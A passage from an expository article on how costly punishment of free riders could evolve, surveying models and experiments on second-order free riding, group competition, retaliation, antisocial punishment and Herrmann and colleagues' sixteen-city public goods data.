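or when fewer than two thirds of the population are punishers.

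In a population made up entirely of punishers, free riders do badly at first, but a few keep appearing through error or mutation. When free riders make up 1% of the population, punishers earn 0.06 tokens less than second-order free riders, who contribute but do not punish. Second-order free riders therefore slowly become more common, and once they exceed a third of the population, free riding becomes profitable. As free riders multiply, the cost to each remaining punisher rises, reaching 3 tokens when half the population free rides. The punishers disappear first, and then the other contributors.

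Cooperation cannot easily restart because, as the first section showed, a lone punisher in a group of free riders ends the round with 2 tokens, while each free rider ends with 22. An explanation of punishment therefore has to show both how punishers become common and how they persist once they are.

Second-order free riders would be no threat if people could not contribute without also punishing. The population would then contain only punishers and free riders, and punishers would earn more than free riders as long as free riders made up less than a quarter of it. Some models of strong reciprocity assume this link between contributing and punishing. Yamagishi and colleagues found that people who punished mistreatment of others were also generous in other games, which gives the assumption some support.

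The link between contributing and punishing is hard to test in the public goods game. A person who gives generously when others can punish may only fear being punished, and a person who gives little may expect others to give little too. Even if the two traits often occur together today, a person would still save money if a mutation or a change of habit led them to stop punishing but keep contributing.

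### Competition between groups

Boyd, Gintis, Bowles and Peter Richerson proposed in 2003 that punishers persist because groups compete. Their argument depends on punishment costing less as free riders become rare, while the cost of contributing stays the same. Contributing costs 12 tokens per round, and punishing costs 6*d* tokens, where *d* is the fraction of free riders. When 1% of a group free rides, selection within the group is 200 times stronger against contributing than against punishing.

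Competition between groups can sustain punishment if groups sometimes fight, groups with fewer free riders usually win, and the winners' habits replace the losers'. A group without punishment fills with free riders and usually loses. In a group with many punishers, free riders are rare, so punishers rarely have to punish and are only slightly worse off than members who cooperate but don't punish. Competition between groups then has to offset only this small disadvantage. In computer simulations with conditions meant to resemble early human societies, this process sustained both punishment and cooperation in much larger groups than could have stayed cooperative without punishment.

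Group selection on ordinary altruism usually fails because migration mixes the groups, and free riders spread faster inside groups than cooperative groups can replace other groups. The 2003 model works because punishment slows the spread of free riders within groups, but it still requires that groups compete often and mix little. Its individuals copy successful neighbours, so it describes the spread of customs more directly than the spread of genes. Henrich and Boyd had shown in 2001 that even a weak tendency to copy the majority can keep punishment common. If most people punish, this tendency is enough to outweigh a loss of 0.06.

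Customs can spread between groups without conquest. Scientific American's *The Lure of Punishment* describes a German experiment in which players chose before every round between a group that allowed punishment and one that forbade it, after seeing what each group had earned. Over time, the group with punishment won out, because its members earned more once cooperation had taken hold and players moved to where earnings were higher. In the model, too, less successful groups could copy more successful ones. But the experimenters had written both sets of rules in advance, so the experiment does not show how punishers became common in the first group that had any.

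### Permission to stay out

In 2007, Christoph Hauert and colleagues offered an answer that doesn't require competition between groups. They let individuals refuse to play and become *loners*, who get a small but certain income. A loner gets more than someone playing in a group of free riders, but less than someone playing in a group of contributors.

Suppose each participant can pay 1 token into a pot that is tripled and shared equally among all participants, while loners, who opt out, receive 1 token. Participants each gain 2 tokens if everyone contributes and nothing if everyone free rides, so loners do better and spread when free riders are common. Groups then shrink. A contributor gets back 0.6 tokens for each token paid in a group of five but 1.5 in a pair, so contributing becomes profitable. Contributors increase, groups grow, free riding becomes profitable again, and the cycle repeats.

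Without punishment the cycle would continue indefinitely. When punishment is possible, a population of contributors sometimes becomes a population of punishers by chance, since punishers lose nothing while there are no free riders to punish. Free riders then cannot return until non-punishing contributors have drifted back to a high share, which may take a long time. Hauert's populations mostly ended up as free riders when taking part was compulsory, but punishers prevailed most of the time when it was voluntary, because the freedom to leave let cooperation restart repeatedly and punishment then sustained it.

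Hauert's model assumes a population small enough for chance to matter, and an outside income between what people earn when everyone free rides and what they earn when everyone contributes. It also assumes that people can opt out, which is impossible for some shared problems, such as the defence of a village. Its most restrictive assumption is that only contributors can punish, and that they punish only free riders. If loners, the people who opt out, could punish those who take part, they could stop cooperation from restarting. In models where every type can punish every other, those who punish free riders lose their advantage, and punishment no longer makes cooperation more successful.

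### Punishing together

The lone punisher who ended with 2 tokens lost out by acting alone. In the model of Boyd, Gintis and Bowles (2010), each potential punisher incurs a small cost to signal willingness to punish, and acts only if enough others have signalled too. Punishers therefore lose little when they are rare. Boyd and colleagues also assume that a group can subdue a free rider at a lower cost than one person could, as when several people confront a bully.

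Suppose the members of a group of four contribute only if at least three of them have signalled. Each member earns 32 tokens a round if everyone contributes and 20 if everyone keeps their tokens. A member who supplies the third signal therefore gains 12 tokens a round, minus the costs of signalling and of any punishment. If the group stays together, that member profits by punishing.

A fourth signal would add nothing, so a potential fourth signaler does better by staying silent. The population settles on a mixture of punishers and non-punishers. Second-order free riders persist but cannot drive out the punishers, because as punishers become scarcer, more groups fall one signal short and signals become valuable again.

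Punishment still has trouble spreading when punishers are rare. If 1% of a population signals a willingness to punish and groups form at random, the chance that a given signaller finds at least two others among three companions is about 3 in 10,000. Punishers therefore have to meet each other somewhat more often than chance, for example because groups include relatives. Boyd and colleagues found that a small amount of this was enough. Punishers also need groups that last, signals that are hard to fake, and punishment that burdens each of them less as more join in. Under these assumptions a punisher gains personally, so punishing is no longer altruistic in the evolutionary sense, though a participant in a single anonymous game might still lose by it.

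Groups can also limit the cost of punishment by giving the task to one person. *Constraining Free Riding in Public Goods Games* reports an experiment with 136 students at the University of Kent in which a single member with the power to punish could sustain cooperation. Groups earned more than when everyone could punish, because only one member paid to punish each free rider. This still depends on that person being willing to bear the whole cost.

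### Punishing at the border

The models so far mix the members of a population freely or sort them into separate groups. Lee, Cleveland and Szolnoki (2025), in *Context-sensitive norm enforcement reduces sanctioning costs in spatial public goods games*, placed players on a grid. Each player takes part in five overlapping groups of close neighbours and sometimes copies a neighbour who has earned more. Punishers and non-punishing contributors earn the same when no free riders are nearby. When free riders are close and the return on contributions is low, free riders displace non-punishing contributors, who therefore often disappear before they can exploit the punishers.

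Lee and colleagues had some punishers double both the fine and their own spending in groups where at least half the members contributed. Free riders died out at fines 10 to 20% lower than under the opposite rule, in which punishers doubled both where fewer than half contributed. Heavy punishment expanded cooperative areas when used at their edges, but wasted resources when used among free riders. When the return on contributions was low, punishers could not persist once they had to spend about 0.7 of a contribution to punish one free rider, and everyone ended up free riding.

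This result, like that of 2003, depends on people learning from and competing with a limited set of others. Each of these solutions to the second-order problem adds something to the basic game, such as wars between groups, the option not to take part, signalling or interaction among neighbours. The solutions are compatible, and human groups have probably had all of these features at some time. The experiments do not distinguish between them, because a person who pays to punish in Zurich would behave the same way whichever of them had shaped the willingness to punish.

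### "Or anything else"

Boyd and Richerson's 1992 paper, *Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups*, offered another solution. In earlier work on reciprocity, people responded to a free rider by withdrawing their own cooperation, which also hurts the other cooperators and works less well in larger groups. Boyd and Richerson instead let people punish only the offender. This can sustain cooperation in large groups, but it can sustain almost any other behavior too.

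Boyd and Richerson (1992) identified two ways in which punishment could support cooperation. In the first, a punisher gains more from others' cooperation than it costs to force them all to cooperate. Punishers then persist alongside people who cooperate only after being punished. This is most likely in small groups, because coercing more people costs more.

The second way works in groups of any size. Members follow a *moralistic* strategy, in which they cooperate, punish those who don't, and punish anyone who fails to punish. In the four-player example, if a member contributes but saves the 2 tokens needed to punish a free rider, each of the other three punishes that member by removing 6 tokens. This second-order free riding saves 2 tokens and loses 18, so it does not spread.

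But nothing in this calculation depends on what the rule requires. Let a rule cost each member *x* to obey, and let each of the other *n* − 1 members take *h* from anyone who breaks it. If everyone follows the moralistic strategy, obedience pays whenever

*h*(*n* − 1) > *x*

Punishment can sustain a behaviour whether or not it benefits the group. In the public goods game, contributing is stable because a member who breaks the rule saves 12 tokens but loses 18 to punishment. If the rule instead required every member to burn 12 tokens in each round, refusing would save and lose the same amounts, so burning would also be stable, even though everyone would end each round with 8 tokens instead of 20. In a group of fifty, the same punishment from each other member could enforce a rule that cost everyone almost 300 tokens.

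Moralistic punishment explains why a custom persists once most people enforce it, whether the custom is sharing meat, duelling or a dangerous initiation. It does not explain why the enforced custom would be a cooperative one. It also does not help establish a rule that few people enforce yet, since those few would have to punish almost everyone. Which customs a group ends up enforcing would depend largely on its history.

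This weakens the strong-reciprocity position in two ways. First, evidence that people punish free riders, even at a cost and even as bystanders, does not show that punishment evolved because it makes groups cooperate. People might be generally disposed to enforce whatever is customary, and so punish free riders where contributing is the custom. Second, if punishment can stabilise almost any behaviour, something else must favour beneficial behaviours.

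The usual answer is competition between groups. Groups that enforce useful customs prosper, and other groups copy them or are replaced by them. Boyd and Richerson's result helps this answer because punishment makes newcomers adopt the local custom, so migration no longer erases the differences between groups on which such competition depends. But the theory now needs competition between groups to explain why people punish free riding in particular, as well as how punishment survived. That competition may be slow, and a harmful custom can last until a better-organised neighbour arrives.

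Moralistic punishment also requires people to punish those who failed to punish. Laboratory participants readily punish free riders, but there is little experimental evidence of this second-order punishment. The solutions of 2003, 2007 and 2010 don't need it, which is a reason to prefer them, but they assume that those punished are free riders. When Herrmann and colleagues let players in sixteen cities choose whom to punish, some groups punished those who contributed most.

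## Punishment as a service to the punisher

The solutions to the second-order problem, such as competition between groups and optional participation, all assume that punishers lose by punishing. Many biologists, and some psychologists and economists, doubt this. In ordinary life a punisher usually meets the offender again, and neighbours hear what happened. If the offender behaves better afterwards, or a neighbour decides not to try the same thing, the punisher may gain far more than they lost by punishing. On this view, punishment spread because it benefited individual punishers, and it looks altruistic only in laboratory games that prevent them from benefiting in the usual ways.

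### What animals gain by punishing

Clutton-Brock and Parker, whose definition of punishment requires the punisher to end up better off, argued in 1995 that animals punish for many purposes besides keeping a partner cooperative. Dominant animals punish to keep their rank, parents punish to discipline their young, and some animals punish prospective mates.

Naked mole rat queens attack workers that do too little, and the queens of *Polistes* wasps chase, push and bite lazy workers, according to *Optimizing the social utility of judicial punishment*. *Human and nonhuman norms* describes how brown-headed cowbirds, which lay their eggs in other birds' nests, destroy the whole nest of a host that throws the egg out. Raihani and Bshary report that male vervet monkeys punish females who start fights with neighbouring groups, while females punish males who stay out of them. This looks more like each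 sex pursuing its own interest than enforcing a common rule.

Clutton-Brock and Parker also considered the risk of retaliation. Punishment should evolve more easily where a steep hierarchy protects the punisher than among equals. *No evidence for punishment in communally nursing female house mice* reports that females who nurse their young together did not punish partners who did less than their share, and describes a growing list of species in which punishment seems to play no part in cooperation.

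The best evidence that punishment benefits the punisher comes from cleaner fish, which eat parasites off larger fish, called clients, but prefer the clients' mucus. A client that loses mucus often swims away. When a male and a female clean the same client and the female bites it, the male loses his meal too, and he often chases her.

In *Punishers Benefit From Third-Party Punishment in Fish* (2010), Raihani, Grutter and Bshary tested whether a male cleaner fish benefits from chasing his female partner. They trained eight pairs to feed from acrylic plates holding fish flake and prawn. The fish prefer prawn, but when one ate it, the experimenters removed the plate at once, as a bitten client would leave. They offered a second plate 60 seconds later.

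Females that a male had chased ate less prawn from the second plate, and the males ate more food in total. When the experimenters put up a partition that prevented chasing, females that had cheated once were just as likely to cheat again, and the males gained nothing, so the females were responding to the chase and not merely to losing the first plate. The experiment used only eight pairs and did not measure what a male loses by chasing.

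Raihani and colleagues call the male a third party because the client is the one bitten, but he also has a stake, since he loses food. They suggest that this self-serving punishment may have been a step towards the human habit of punishing wrongs done to strangers. Chimpanzees do not seem to have developed that habit, since in experiments they have not punished thieves that stole from others.

### The mismatch argument

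The students in Fehr and Gächter's experiments punished people they would never meet again, so unlike the male cleaner fish, they could not expect a better-behaved partner in return. Psychologists including Leda Cosmides and John Tooby argue that human minds evolved in small groups, where people usually met again and somebody was usually watching. On this view, the students brought the resulting habits into the laboratory, and the experimenter's promise of anonymity did not stop them from getting angry.

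A habit of punishing free riders, even in encounters that turn out to be one-off, could benefit the punisher. In the standard public goods game, a player who spends 5 tokens punishing a free rider receives 40 extra tokens if the free rider then contributes everything for five rounds, and loses only the 5 tokens if the encounter ends there. Someone who could not tell which encounters would continue would therefore gain on average by punishing every time, as long as more than one encounter in eight continued in this way.

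Critics reply that people can tell whether they will interact again. Fehr and Gächter's student participants contributed more in groups that stayed together than in groups that changed. Raihani and Bshary also cite several studies in which players punished more in the last round than in earlier rounds. Those players had noticed that the game was ending, but someone who punishes to change future behaviour would then punish less.

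People may know when a game is ending but have little control over their anger. This defense makes the mismatch argument hard to test, because any punishment of a stranger then counts as a mistake. It is more useful to vary what the punisher might gain. Raihani and Bshary cite work by Max Krasnow and colleagues, who found that people were more willing to punish a cheat on someone else's behalf if they believed the cheat would harm them too, as one would expect if punishment protects the punisher. In some experiments, however, people have paid to punish even when the target would never find out, so the punishment could not deter anybody.

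### Do punishers earn more?

If punishment benefits the punisher when people meet repeatedly, punishers should do well in a repeated game. Dreber, Rand and colleagues tested this in *Winners don't punish* with 104 students in the Boston area. Pairs played a prisoner's dilemma in which each round had a three-quarters chance of being followed by another. When a game ended, the computer matched each player with someone new. Some sessions allowed only cooperation and defection. In the others, players could also punish, which cost them 1 unit and took 4 from their partner.

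The table gives the payoffs in the version where cooperating cost 1 unit and gave the partner 2.

| Payoff to the player in this row | Partner cooperates | Partner defects | Partner punishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 1 | −2 | −5 |
| Defect | 2 | 0 | −3 |
| Punish | 1 | −2 | −5 |

Cooperating and punishing cost the player the same. Against a partner who keeps defecting, a player who punishes earns 2 units less in that round than one who defects. A pair plays three more rounds on average, and each player earns 1 unit more per round from mutual cooperation than from mutual defection. Punishing is therefore worthwhile only if it makes the partner at least about 67 percentage points more likely to start cooperating than defecting would. In a second version, where cooperating gave the partner 3 units, a difference of about 33 points would be enough.

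The option to punish raised the share of cooperative choices from 21% to 52% in the first version and from 43% to 60% in the second. It did not significantly change average earnings in either. Players who punished more earned less, while how often they cooperated or defected had no clear relation to earnings. The five highest earners in the first version never punished.

To check whether punishers earned less simply because they happened to meet more defectors, Dreber and colleagues looked only at what players did immediately after a partner had defected. High earners usually defected in return, and low earners were more likely to punish. Dreber and colleagues concluded that punishment probably evolved for some purpose other than cooperation, such as forcing others into submission.

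The result counts against the view that punishers profit by reforming their partners. The winners may still have benefited from punishment, though. Cooperation was more common when players could punish, and a player who never punished could still gain from partners who cooperated for fear that he might.

Simon Gächter, Elke Renner and Martin Sefton (2008) thought such experiments were too short. *Why punishment is worth it in the end* (Yong, 2008) describes how they had 207 people play a public goods game in fixed groups of three, for either ten or fifty rounds, a length the players knew in advance. Each player had 20 tokens a round, and every token put in the pot paid half a token to each member of the group. In some groups, players could also spend 1 token to remove 3 from another member.

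| Effect of being able to punish, in tokens per player per round | Ten rounds | Fifty rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Contributions | +3.6 | +9.6 |
| Earnings | −4.7 | about +3 |

Players in the long game contributed more and punished less even in the first ten rounds, so they did not need forty rounds of experience to learn to cooperate. *The benefits of punishment* (2008), a release from the University of Nottingham, attributes this to the possibility of sanctions, which players seldom had to carry out. Earnings fell sharply in the fiftieth round, when some players tried to get away with contributing less and others punished them without fear of the consequences.

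In Boston, Dreber and colleagues compared punishers with other players in the same game, whereas in Nottingham, Gächter, Renner and Sefton compared games with and without punishment. Suppose two members of a Nottingham group contribute everything and the third contributes nothing. The contributors earn 20 tokens each and the free rider earns 40. A contributor who spends 4 tokens on punishment takes 12 from the free rider, more than the 10 gained by free riding. If the free rider contributes everything in the next round, everyone earns 30, and the punisher's extra 10 tokens more than cover the 4 spent.

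The other contributor also earns 10 more, without paying anything. Each would rather the other did the punishing, but would rather punish than have nobody do it. Game theorists call this a *volunteer's dilemma*, and Raihani and Bshary think it describes punishment in groups better than altruism does. A punisher may earn less than a companion who held back but still more than if nobody had acted, so punishing is self-interested provided that the target reforms and nobody else was about to punish.

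### When the target can hit back

A free rider in the Nottingham game could not find out who had punished him. Nikiforakis (2008), in *Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games*, let players punish those who had punished them. Contributors became less willing to punish free riders, cooperation collapsed, and groups earned less than groups that could not punish at all. An earlier draft, Nikiforakis (2004), reports that this happened whether or not group membership changed, as players squandered their money in confrontations.

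*In the long-run we are all dead* (Engelmann and Nikiforakis, 2012) then tested whether a longer game would make punishment beneficial, as it had in Nottingham. In Melbourne, 120 students played 30 rounds of the standard game in fixed groups of four, with ten groups in each of three versions. One version had no punishment. In another, members could punish once per round, and their identification numbers changed every round so that nobody could pursue a grudge.

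In the third version, members kept their numbers, and each round of punishment led to another until everyone stopped or ran out of money. Players could take revenge, punish those who had failed to punish, or wait to see what others did.

| Rounds 16 to 30, tokens per player per round | Contribution | Earnings | Lost to punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No punishment | 4.5 | 22.7 | – |
| One anonymous chance to punish | 14.8 | 27.7 | 1.2 |
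| Unlimited, identifiable punishment | 12.5 | 24.3 | 3.2 |

The last column is the difference between what players earned and what they would have earned from the same contributions without punishment. Contributions were similar in the two versions with punishment, but punishment cost more when punishers were not anonymous, because some players began feuds and spending on punishment did not decline over time as it did in the anonymous version.

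Only groups in the anonymous version earned significantly more than groups without punishment. Earnings in the two versions with punishment did not differ significantly, so ten groups in each are too few to show that revenge cancels the gains. But the results do show that the Nottingham finding may not hold where people know who punished them, as they usually do outside a laboratory.

Mistakes about who contributed, like revenge, can keep punishment from raising earnings. Ambrus and Greiner (2011) ran long public goods games in which players could not observe each other's contributions perfectly. Punishment of ordinary severity reduced earnings even in the long run. Very severe punishment left earnings about the same as without punishment, because the gains from extra cooperation only offset its cost.

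It is also uncertain whether punishment itself reforms free riders. Fehr and Gächter found that most people punished for contributing too little gave more in the next round. Raihani and Bshary point out that many people give more whenever others do, and that some analyses did not separate this from the effect of being punished. In two-player games, the effect of punishment disappeared once researchers controlled for whether the partner had cooperated.

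In *The Effect of Power Asymmetries on Cooperation and Punishment*, Bone, Wallace and colleagues (2015) gave one of the two players more power to punish, since animals with a secure rank should be the ones that profit from punishing. Defectors were most likely to start cooperating if their partner cooperated. Punishing them as well brought no further benefit and sometimes made them more likely to defect and retaliate.

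Punishment may still work by reassuring people who are willing to give if others do. In an experiment by Oliver Kirchkamp and Wladislaw Mill that Raihani and Bshary describe, the threat of punishment increased the number of free riders, yet total contributions rose. Conditional givers contributed more, apparently because they trusted the threat to keep others in line. Such a threat can raise contributions without turning free riders into contributors, and most of its benefit goes to people other than the punisher.

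### Punishment outside the laboratory

If real punishers risk revenge, there should be fewer of them than laboratory games suggest. The philosopher Francesco Guala, the psychologist Nicolas Baumard and others argue that this is the case, and that people seldom punish a wrongdoer on their own initiative when doing so leaves them worse off. Raihani and Bshary share this concern. They think the games may have inflated the amount of punishment, because in many of them a player who resents a free rider can only pay to punish or do nothing.

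Elsewhere people can respond to an offender with less effort or risk. They can stop helping the offender, leave, or make the offender compensate the victim. Inuit opponents settled quarrels by taking turns to ridicule each other in song, and the Ju/'hoansi of southern Africa prefer mockery and criticism to violence. A Cheyenne whose belongings were stolen might remark that he would have given them to the thief if he had known the thief wanted them.

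Some field experiments had similar results. Loukas Balafoutas and colleagues found that people tended to withhold help from offenders instead of confronting them. Engelmann and Nikiforakis cite another experiment, by Balafoutas and Nikiforakis, in which fear of counter-punishment was an important reason people did not punish strangers who broke a norm.

Defenders of costly punishment have a strong counterexample to the idea that punishment serves the punisher. The Turkana are herders in northern Kenya who raid neighbouring groups. Sarah Mathew and Robert Boyd reported that when a Turkana man stays away from a raid or behaves like a coward, men of his own age beat him. These men bear the cost of punishing him, and the whole community benefits if raiders turn up and fight.

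Raihani and Bshary raise two difficulties. Nobody has been able to compare Turkana raids with raids where punishment was impossible, and men may have other reasons to go, including captured livestock and better marriage prospects. The Turkana also punish only after reaching a consensus, and they disapprove of anyone who punishes without one. This looks more like the coordinated punishment in the 2010 model of Boyd, Gintis and Bowles, where sharing the task leaves each punisher with little to lose, than like a student in Zurich deciding alone to spend tokens on punishment.

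A more general reply is that a threat that works perfectly never has to be carried out. Live Science's *Threat of Punishment Works, Study Suggests* reports that Gächter explained his own results this way, saying that free riders know there are punishers about and behave accordingly, so punishment is rarely needed. If so, counting how often people in a village punish each other cannot show how much punishment matters there. The field evidence does count against the claim that people will readily punish offenders alone and at their own expense, but much less against the idea that the possibility of punishment, usually by several people together, keeps others honest.

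### What bystanders think of punishers

A punisher who gains nothing from the target may still benefit if the punishment deters others from refusing to cooperate with the punisher. Miguel dos Santos and colleagues tested this with a game in which one player could help another, who could punish a refusal. Players spent more on punishment when future partners would learn of it, and they were more likely to help partners who had a reputation for punishing.

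Punishing a wrong done to somebody else might also signal that the punisher is trustworthy. Suppose that being trusted is worth 4 tokens, and that punishing a cheat costs an honest person 2 tokens but a dishonest person 6, perhaps because dishonest people have more to fear from making enemies. Then only honest people gain by punishing, so onlookers have good reason to trust punishers.

However, someone who wants to look good can also compensate the victim, which harms nobody. Raihani and Bshary (2015) found that, in the words of their title, "third-party punishers are rewarded, but third-party helpers even more so." Most studies in their later review found that people dislike punishers. They list experiments by Jillian Jordan and colleagues among the exceptions, in which onlookers could more or less rule out a selfish motive.

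Observers look for selfish motives behind punishment. In an experiment by Erte Xiao, some players could deceive a partner for money, and the partner could punish them. Observers were less likely to believe that a player had deceived the partner when the partner profited from punishing.

Targets also respond to who is punishing them and why. Participants in Uganda were more than twice as likely to raise their contributions after being punished by a monitor they had elected as after being punished by one chosen at random. In Liberia, punishment by leaders increased cooperation only if the leaders received a flat fee and earned nothing extra by punishing. Punishment can therefore serve the punisher only so far, because the more obviously punishers gain, the less their targets seem to reform and the less bystanders approve.

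### Punishing to get ahead

Raihani and Bshary also conclude that people may be right to suspect punishers, because many of them are competing. In their account, punishment can benefit the punisher immediately by lowering a rival's payoff or status, even if the target never behaves better. They compare it with eviction among coral gobies, fish whose females form a hierarchy by size. A dominant female may evict a subordinate that grows too close to her own size, and she benefits as soon as the rival is gone. Raihani and Bshary would define punishment solely as an act that lowers the immediate payoffs of both parties, which would leave little to distinguish it from spite in the economic sense.

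Cheating usually leaves the victim both poorer than before and poorer than the cheat, so most games cannot show which of the two bothers people. Raihani and Katherine McAuliffe separated them in a game where one player could steal from another. The victim always lost the same amount, but the thief ended up poorer than the victim, equal, or richer. Whether victims punished depended mainly on whether the thief ended up richer. Losing money to a thief who remained poorer did not prompt them to punish.

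In another experiment, by Jonathan Bone and Raihani, punishers usually made the two payoffs equal when they could. When equality was impossible, they often chose the harshest punishment available and ended up with a much higher payoff than the person they punished.

A player who cared only about relative earnings could easily be mistaken for a defender of cooperation. In Fehr and Gächter's 2000 experiment, each punishment point removed a percentage of the target's earnings, so one point would take 4.4 tokens from a lone free rider but only 2.4 from a contributor in the same group. A player who wanted to close an earnings gap would do better to punish the free rider, whatever they thought of free riding.

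When each token spent on punishment removes only one from the target, punishing cannot change the difference in payoffs between the two players. Players then hardly ever punish people who have done nothing wrong, but some still punish defectors. Armin Falk and colleagues found that cooperators in a prisoner's dilemma went on punishing when it could not change this difference, while defectors stopped. Competition therefore explains punishment by defectors better than punishment by cooperators, who seem to have wanted to hurt the person who had exploited them.

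Paál and Bereczkei (2015), in *Punishment as a Means of Competition*, made the rivalry explicit in a public goods game with 80 participants. Contributions fell steadily even though players could punish. How much a player gave had no significant effect on the punishment they handed out or received, and players punished each other to gain a higher rank and more money. Because the experimenters had set up the competition, the study shows that people will readily use punishment to compete, but not whether punishment evolved for that purpose.

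Like other behavior selected for its effect on relative payoff, competitive punishment can spread only where the target is one of a few rivals who matter. Raihani and Bshary accept this limit and expect competitive punishment to become more common as competition becomes more local.

### The same people in different games

Each of these accounts gives punishment a purpose, so punishment should appear where it serves that purpose and not where it defeats it. Eriksson, Cownden and colleagues (2014), in *'Altruistic' and 'antisocial' punishers are one and the same*, examined individual players in the sixteen-city data of Herrmann and colleagues. They classed each contribution as low, median or high for its group. Players punished low contributors at 46% of opportunities, high contributors at 18% and median contributors at 8%.

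Within groups, the players who most often punished low contributors also tended to punish high contributors most often. The average correlation within groups was 0.29, and it was positive in every city, from 0.06 in Athens to 0.65 in Riyadh. People disposed to punish for the good of the group should have punished only low contributors, because punishing low contributors was associated with larger contributions by the group and punishing high contributors with smaller ones.

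Eriksson and colleagues also compared each player's punishment of low contributors with how much that player had given in the ten rounds without punishment, and found an average correlation of −0.01. This is evidence against models of strong reciprocity that avoid the second-order problem by assuming that people who contribute more also punish more. In 2012 Yamagishi and colleagues had likewise found that refusing low offers in the ultimatum game was unrelated to how much people helped others.

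They then ran a new experiment with 160 participants, mostly Swedish students. In some rounds, they reversed the usual conflict by letting another member of the group decide how much of a player's money went into the pot. Each token in the pot paid half a token to each of the four members, so a member who contributed 20 of another player's tokens gained 10 and cost the owner 10, while the group gained 20.

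Owners punished these donors far more often for contributing the owners' money generously than for holding it back. Among players who had punished low contributors but never high ones in the ordinary game, 60% punished a donor at least once for a high contribution on their behalf, while only 37% did so for a low one. Most of these players had seemed to punish for the common good, but they had apparently been objecting to their own losses.

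Players who punished often in the ordinary game also tended to punish often in the reversed one, with an average correlation of 0.30. Eriksson and colleagues reject the objection that some players misunderstood the game and punished at random, because such players would not have spared median contributors or changed their targets so sharply when the rules changed. The correlations are modest, and they vary a great deal between groups because each comes from only four people.

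If a general readiness to punish lies behind both kinds of behaviour, natural selection would have acted on the combined effect of being aggressive, impulsive or sensitive to norms wherever those traits matter, from defending food to quarrelling over rank. It could not have shaped punishment in public goods games separately. A quick-tempered person might lose money in a public goods game but gain respect elsewhere. Eriksson and colleagues leave open whether punishment-prone people help or harm their groups on average.

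## Who gets punished: evidence from sixteen cities

If punishment evolved because it helps groups to cooperate, punishers should leave cooperators alone. Someone who punishes out of revenge, or to get ahead of a rival, has less reason to spare them. The best evidence comes from the sixteen-city data that Eriksson and colleagues re-analysed. Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Simon Gächter gathered the data to learn whether cooperation differs between societies, and found that in some, players punished high contributors as harshly as low ones.

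The 1,120 participants were undergraduates of similar age and middle-class background, most of whom did not know each other. Groups of four played ten rounds of the standard public goods game without punishment and ten with it, and each group stayed together throughout.

The cities that Herrmann and colleagues studied differed greatly in antisocial punishment, which falls on people who gave as much as the punisher or more. They differed only slightly in how much people punished those who gave less. The table lists the cities from least to most antisocial punishment.

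| Average contribution (of 20 tokens) | Without punishment | With punishment | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 | +8.7 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 | +9.2 |
| Nottingham | 6.9 | 15.0 | +8.1 |
| St. Gallen | 10.1 | 16.7 | +6.6 |
| Chengdu | 8.0 | 13.9 | +5.9 |
| Zurich | 9.3 | 16.2 | +6.9 |
| Bonn | 9.2 | 14.5 | +5.3 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 | +6.2 |
| Dnipropetrovsk | 10.6 | 10.9 | +0.3 |
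| Seoul | 7.9 | 14.7 | +6.8 |
| Istanbul | 5.4 | 7.1 | +1.7 |
| Minsk | 10.5 | 12.9 | +2.4 |
| Samara | 9.7 | 11.7 | +2.0 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 | −0.7 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 | −0.7 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 | −0.1 |

With punishment, contributions ranged from 29% of the endowment in Athens to 90% in Boston. Without it, students in Muscat, Minsk and Samara gave slightly more than students in Boston. The first eight cities in the table averaged 8.7 tokens without punishment and 15.8 with it, while the last eight averaged 8.5 and 10.0. The option to punish made no significant difference to contributions in five of the cities. Earlier experiments of this kind in the United States and Western Europe had always found that it raised contributions.

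### Why contributing stopped paying

Antisocial punishment weakens the incentive that punishment is supposed to create. Free riding gains a player 12 tokens, and each deduction point removes 3. If a free rider can expect *F* points from the rest of the group and a full contributor can expect *A*, contributing is worthwhile only when

3(*F* − *A*) > 12

or when free riders receive more than four points beyond what contributors receive. The five points that deter a free rider when contributors receive none are too few when contributors receive two.

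The students' behaviour was consistent with this. Herrmann and colleagues estimated how much players who had given less than the group average raised their contributions for each punishment point they received. The increase was smaller in cities with more antisocial punishment, with a rank correlation of −0.87 (−1 would mean that the two rankings were exact opposites). This could be because of the smaller incentive, or because people in some cities feel less ashamed when others punish them.

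Cities with more antisocial punishment also had lower average contributions (a correlation of −0.90), and the option to punish raised contributions less in those cities (−0.76). Within the same city, groups contributed about 1.3 tokens less in later rounds for each extra point of antisocial punishment, and about 0.5 tokens more for each extra point used to punish free riders.

Some of this may reflect what players expected. Students in cities with more antisocial punishment contributed less even in the first round with punishment, before anybody had used it (−0.78). They may have foreseen that generosity would not protect them from punishment, or something else may have made them both less generous and more inclined to punish.

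*Punishment Strategies across Societies* (2021) re-analyses the same data and also finds that expectations mattered. It sorts players into those who never punished, those who punished only lower contributors, those who punished only equal or higher contributors, and those who punished both. When punishment became possible, contributions rose mainly among players who never punished or punished only lower contributors. Most of their increase came in the first round, before they had seen any punishment.

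In Boston, 45% of players punished only lower contributors and 10% punished in both directions. In Athens, the figures were 10% and 55%. Across the sixteen cities, punishment raised contributions more where a larger share of punishers punished only lower contributors (a correlation of 0.86). But part of this correlation is built into the game. A player who gives all 20 tokens has no higher contributors to punish, so most punishment in a generous group must fall on lower contributors.

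### The punisher's contribution or the group's average

Herrmann and colleagues classify punishment as antisocial when the target gave at least as much as the punisher. This can misclassify punishment that helps the group. Suppose two members give 15 tokens each, a third gives 5 and a fourth gives 3. If the fourth punishes the third, the punishment counts as antisocial. But the third gave well below the average of 9.5 and may respond by giving more.

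Tingting Fu and Louis Putterman therefore classified the punishment in the sixteen cities by the group average, calling it *normal* if the target gave less than the average and *perverse* if the target gave the average or more. Their *Appendix to When is Punishment Harmful to Cooperation?* uses both classifications at once to estimate how each deduction point affected the target's next contribution.

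| Target's contribution | Punisher's contribution | Effect per point, eight least antisocial cities | Effect per point, eight most antisocial cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below average | More than the target's | +0.94 | +0.45 |
| Below average | The same as the target's, or less | +0.93 | +0.23 |
| Average or above | More than the target's | +0.30 (not significant) | −0.11 (not significant) |
| Average or above | The same as the target's, or less | −0.31 | −0.38 |

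In the less antisocial cities, low contributors responded equally well to punishment whether or not the punisher had given more than they had. This makes sense because players could see how their contribution compared with the others' but not who had punished them. A player's contribution relative to the group average predicted their reaction to punishment better than the punisher's contribution did.

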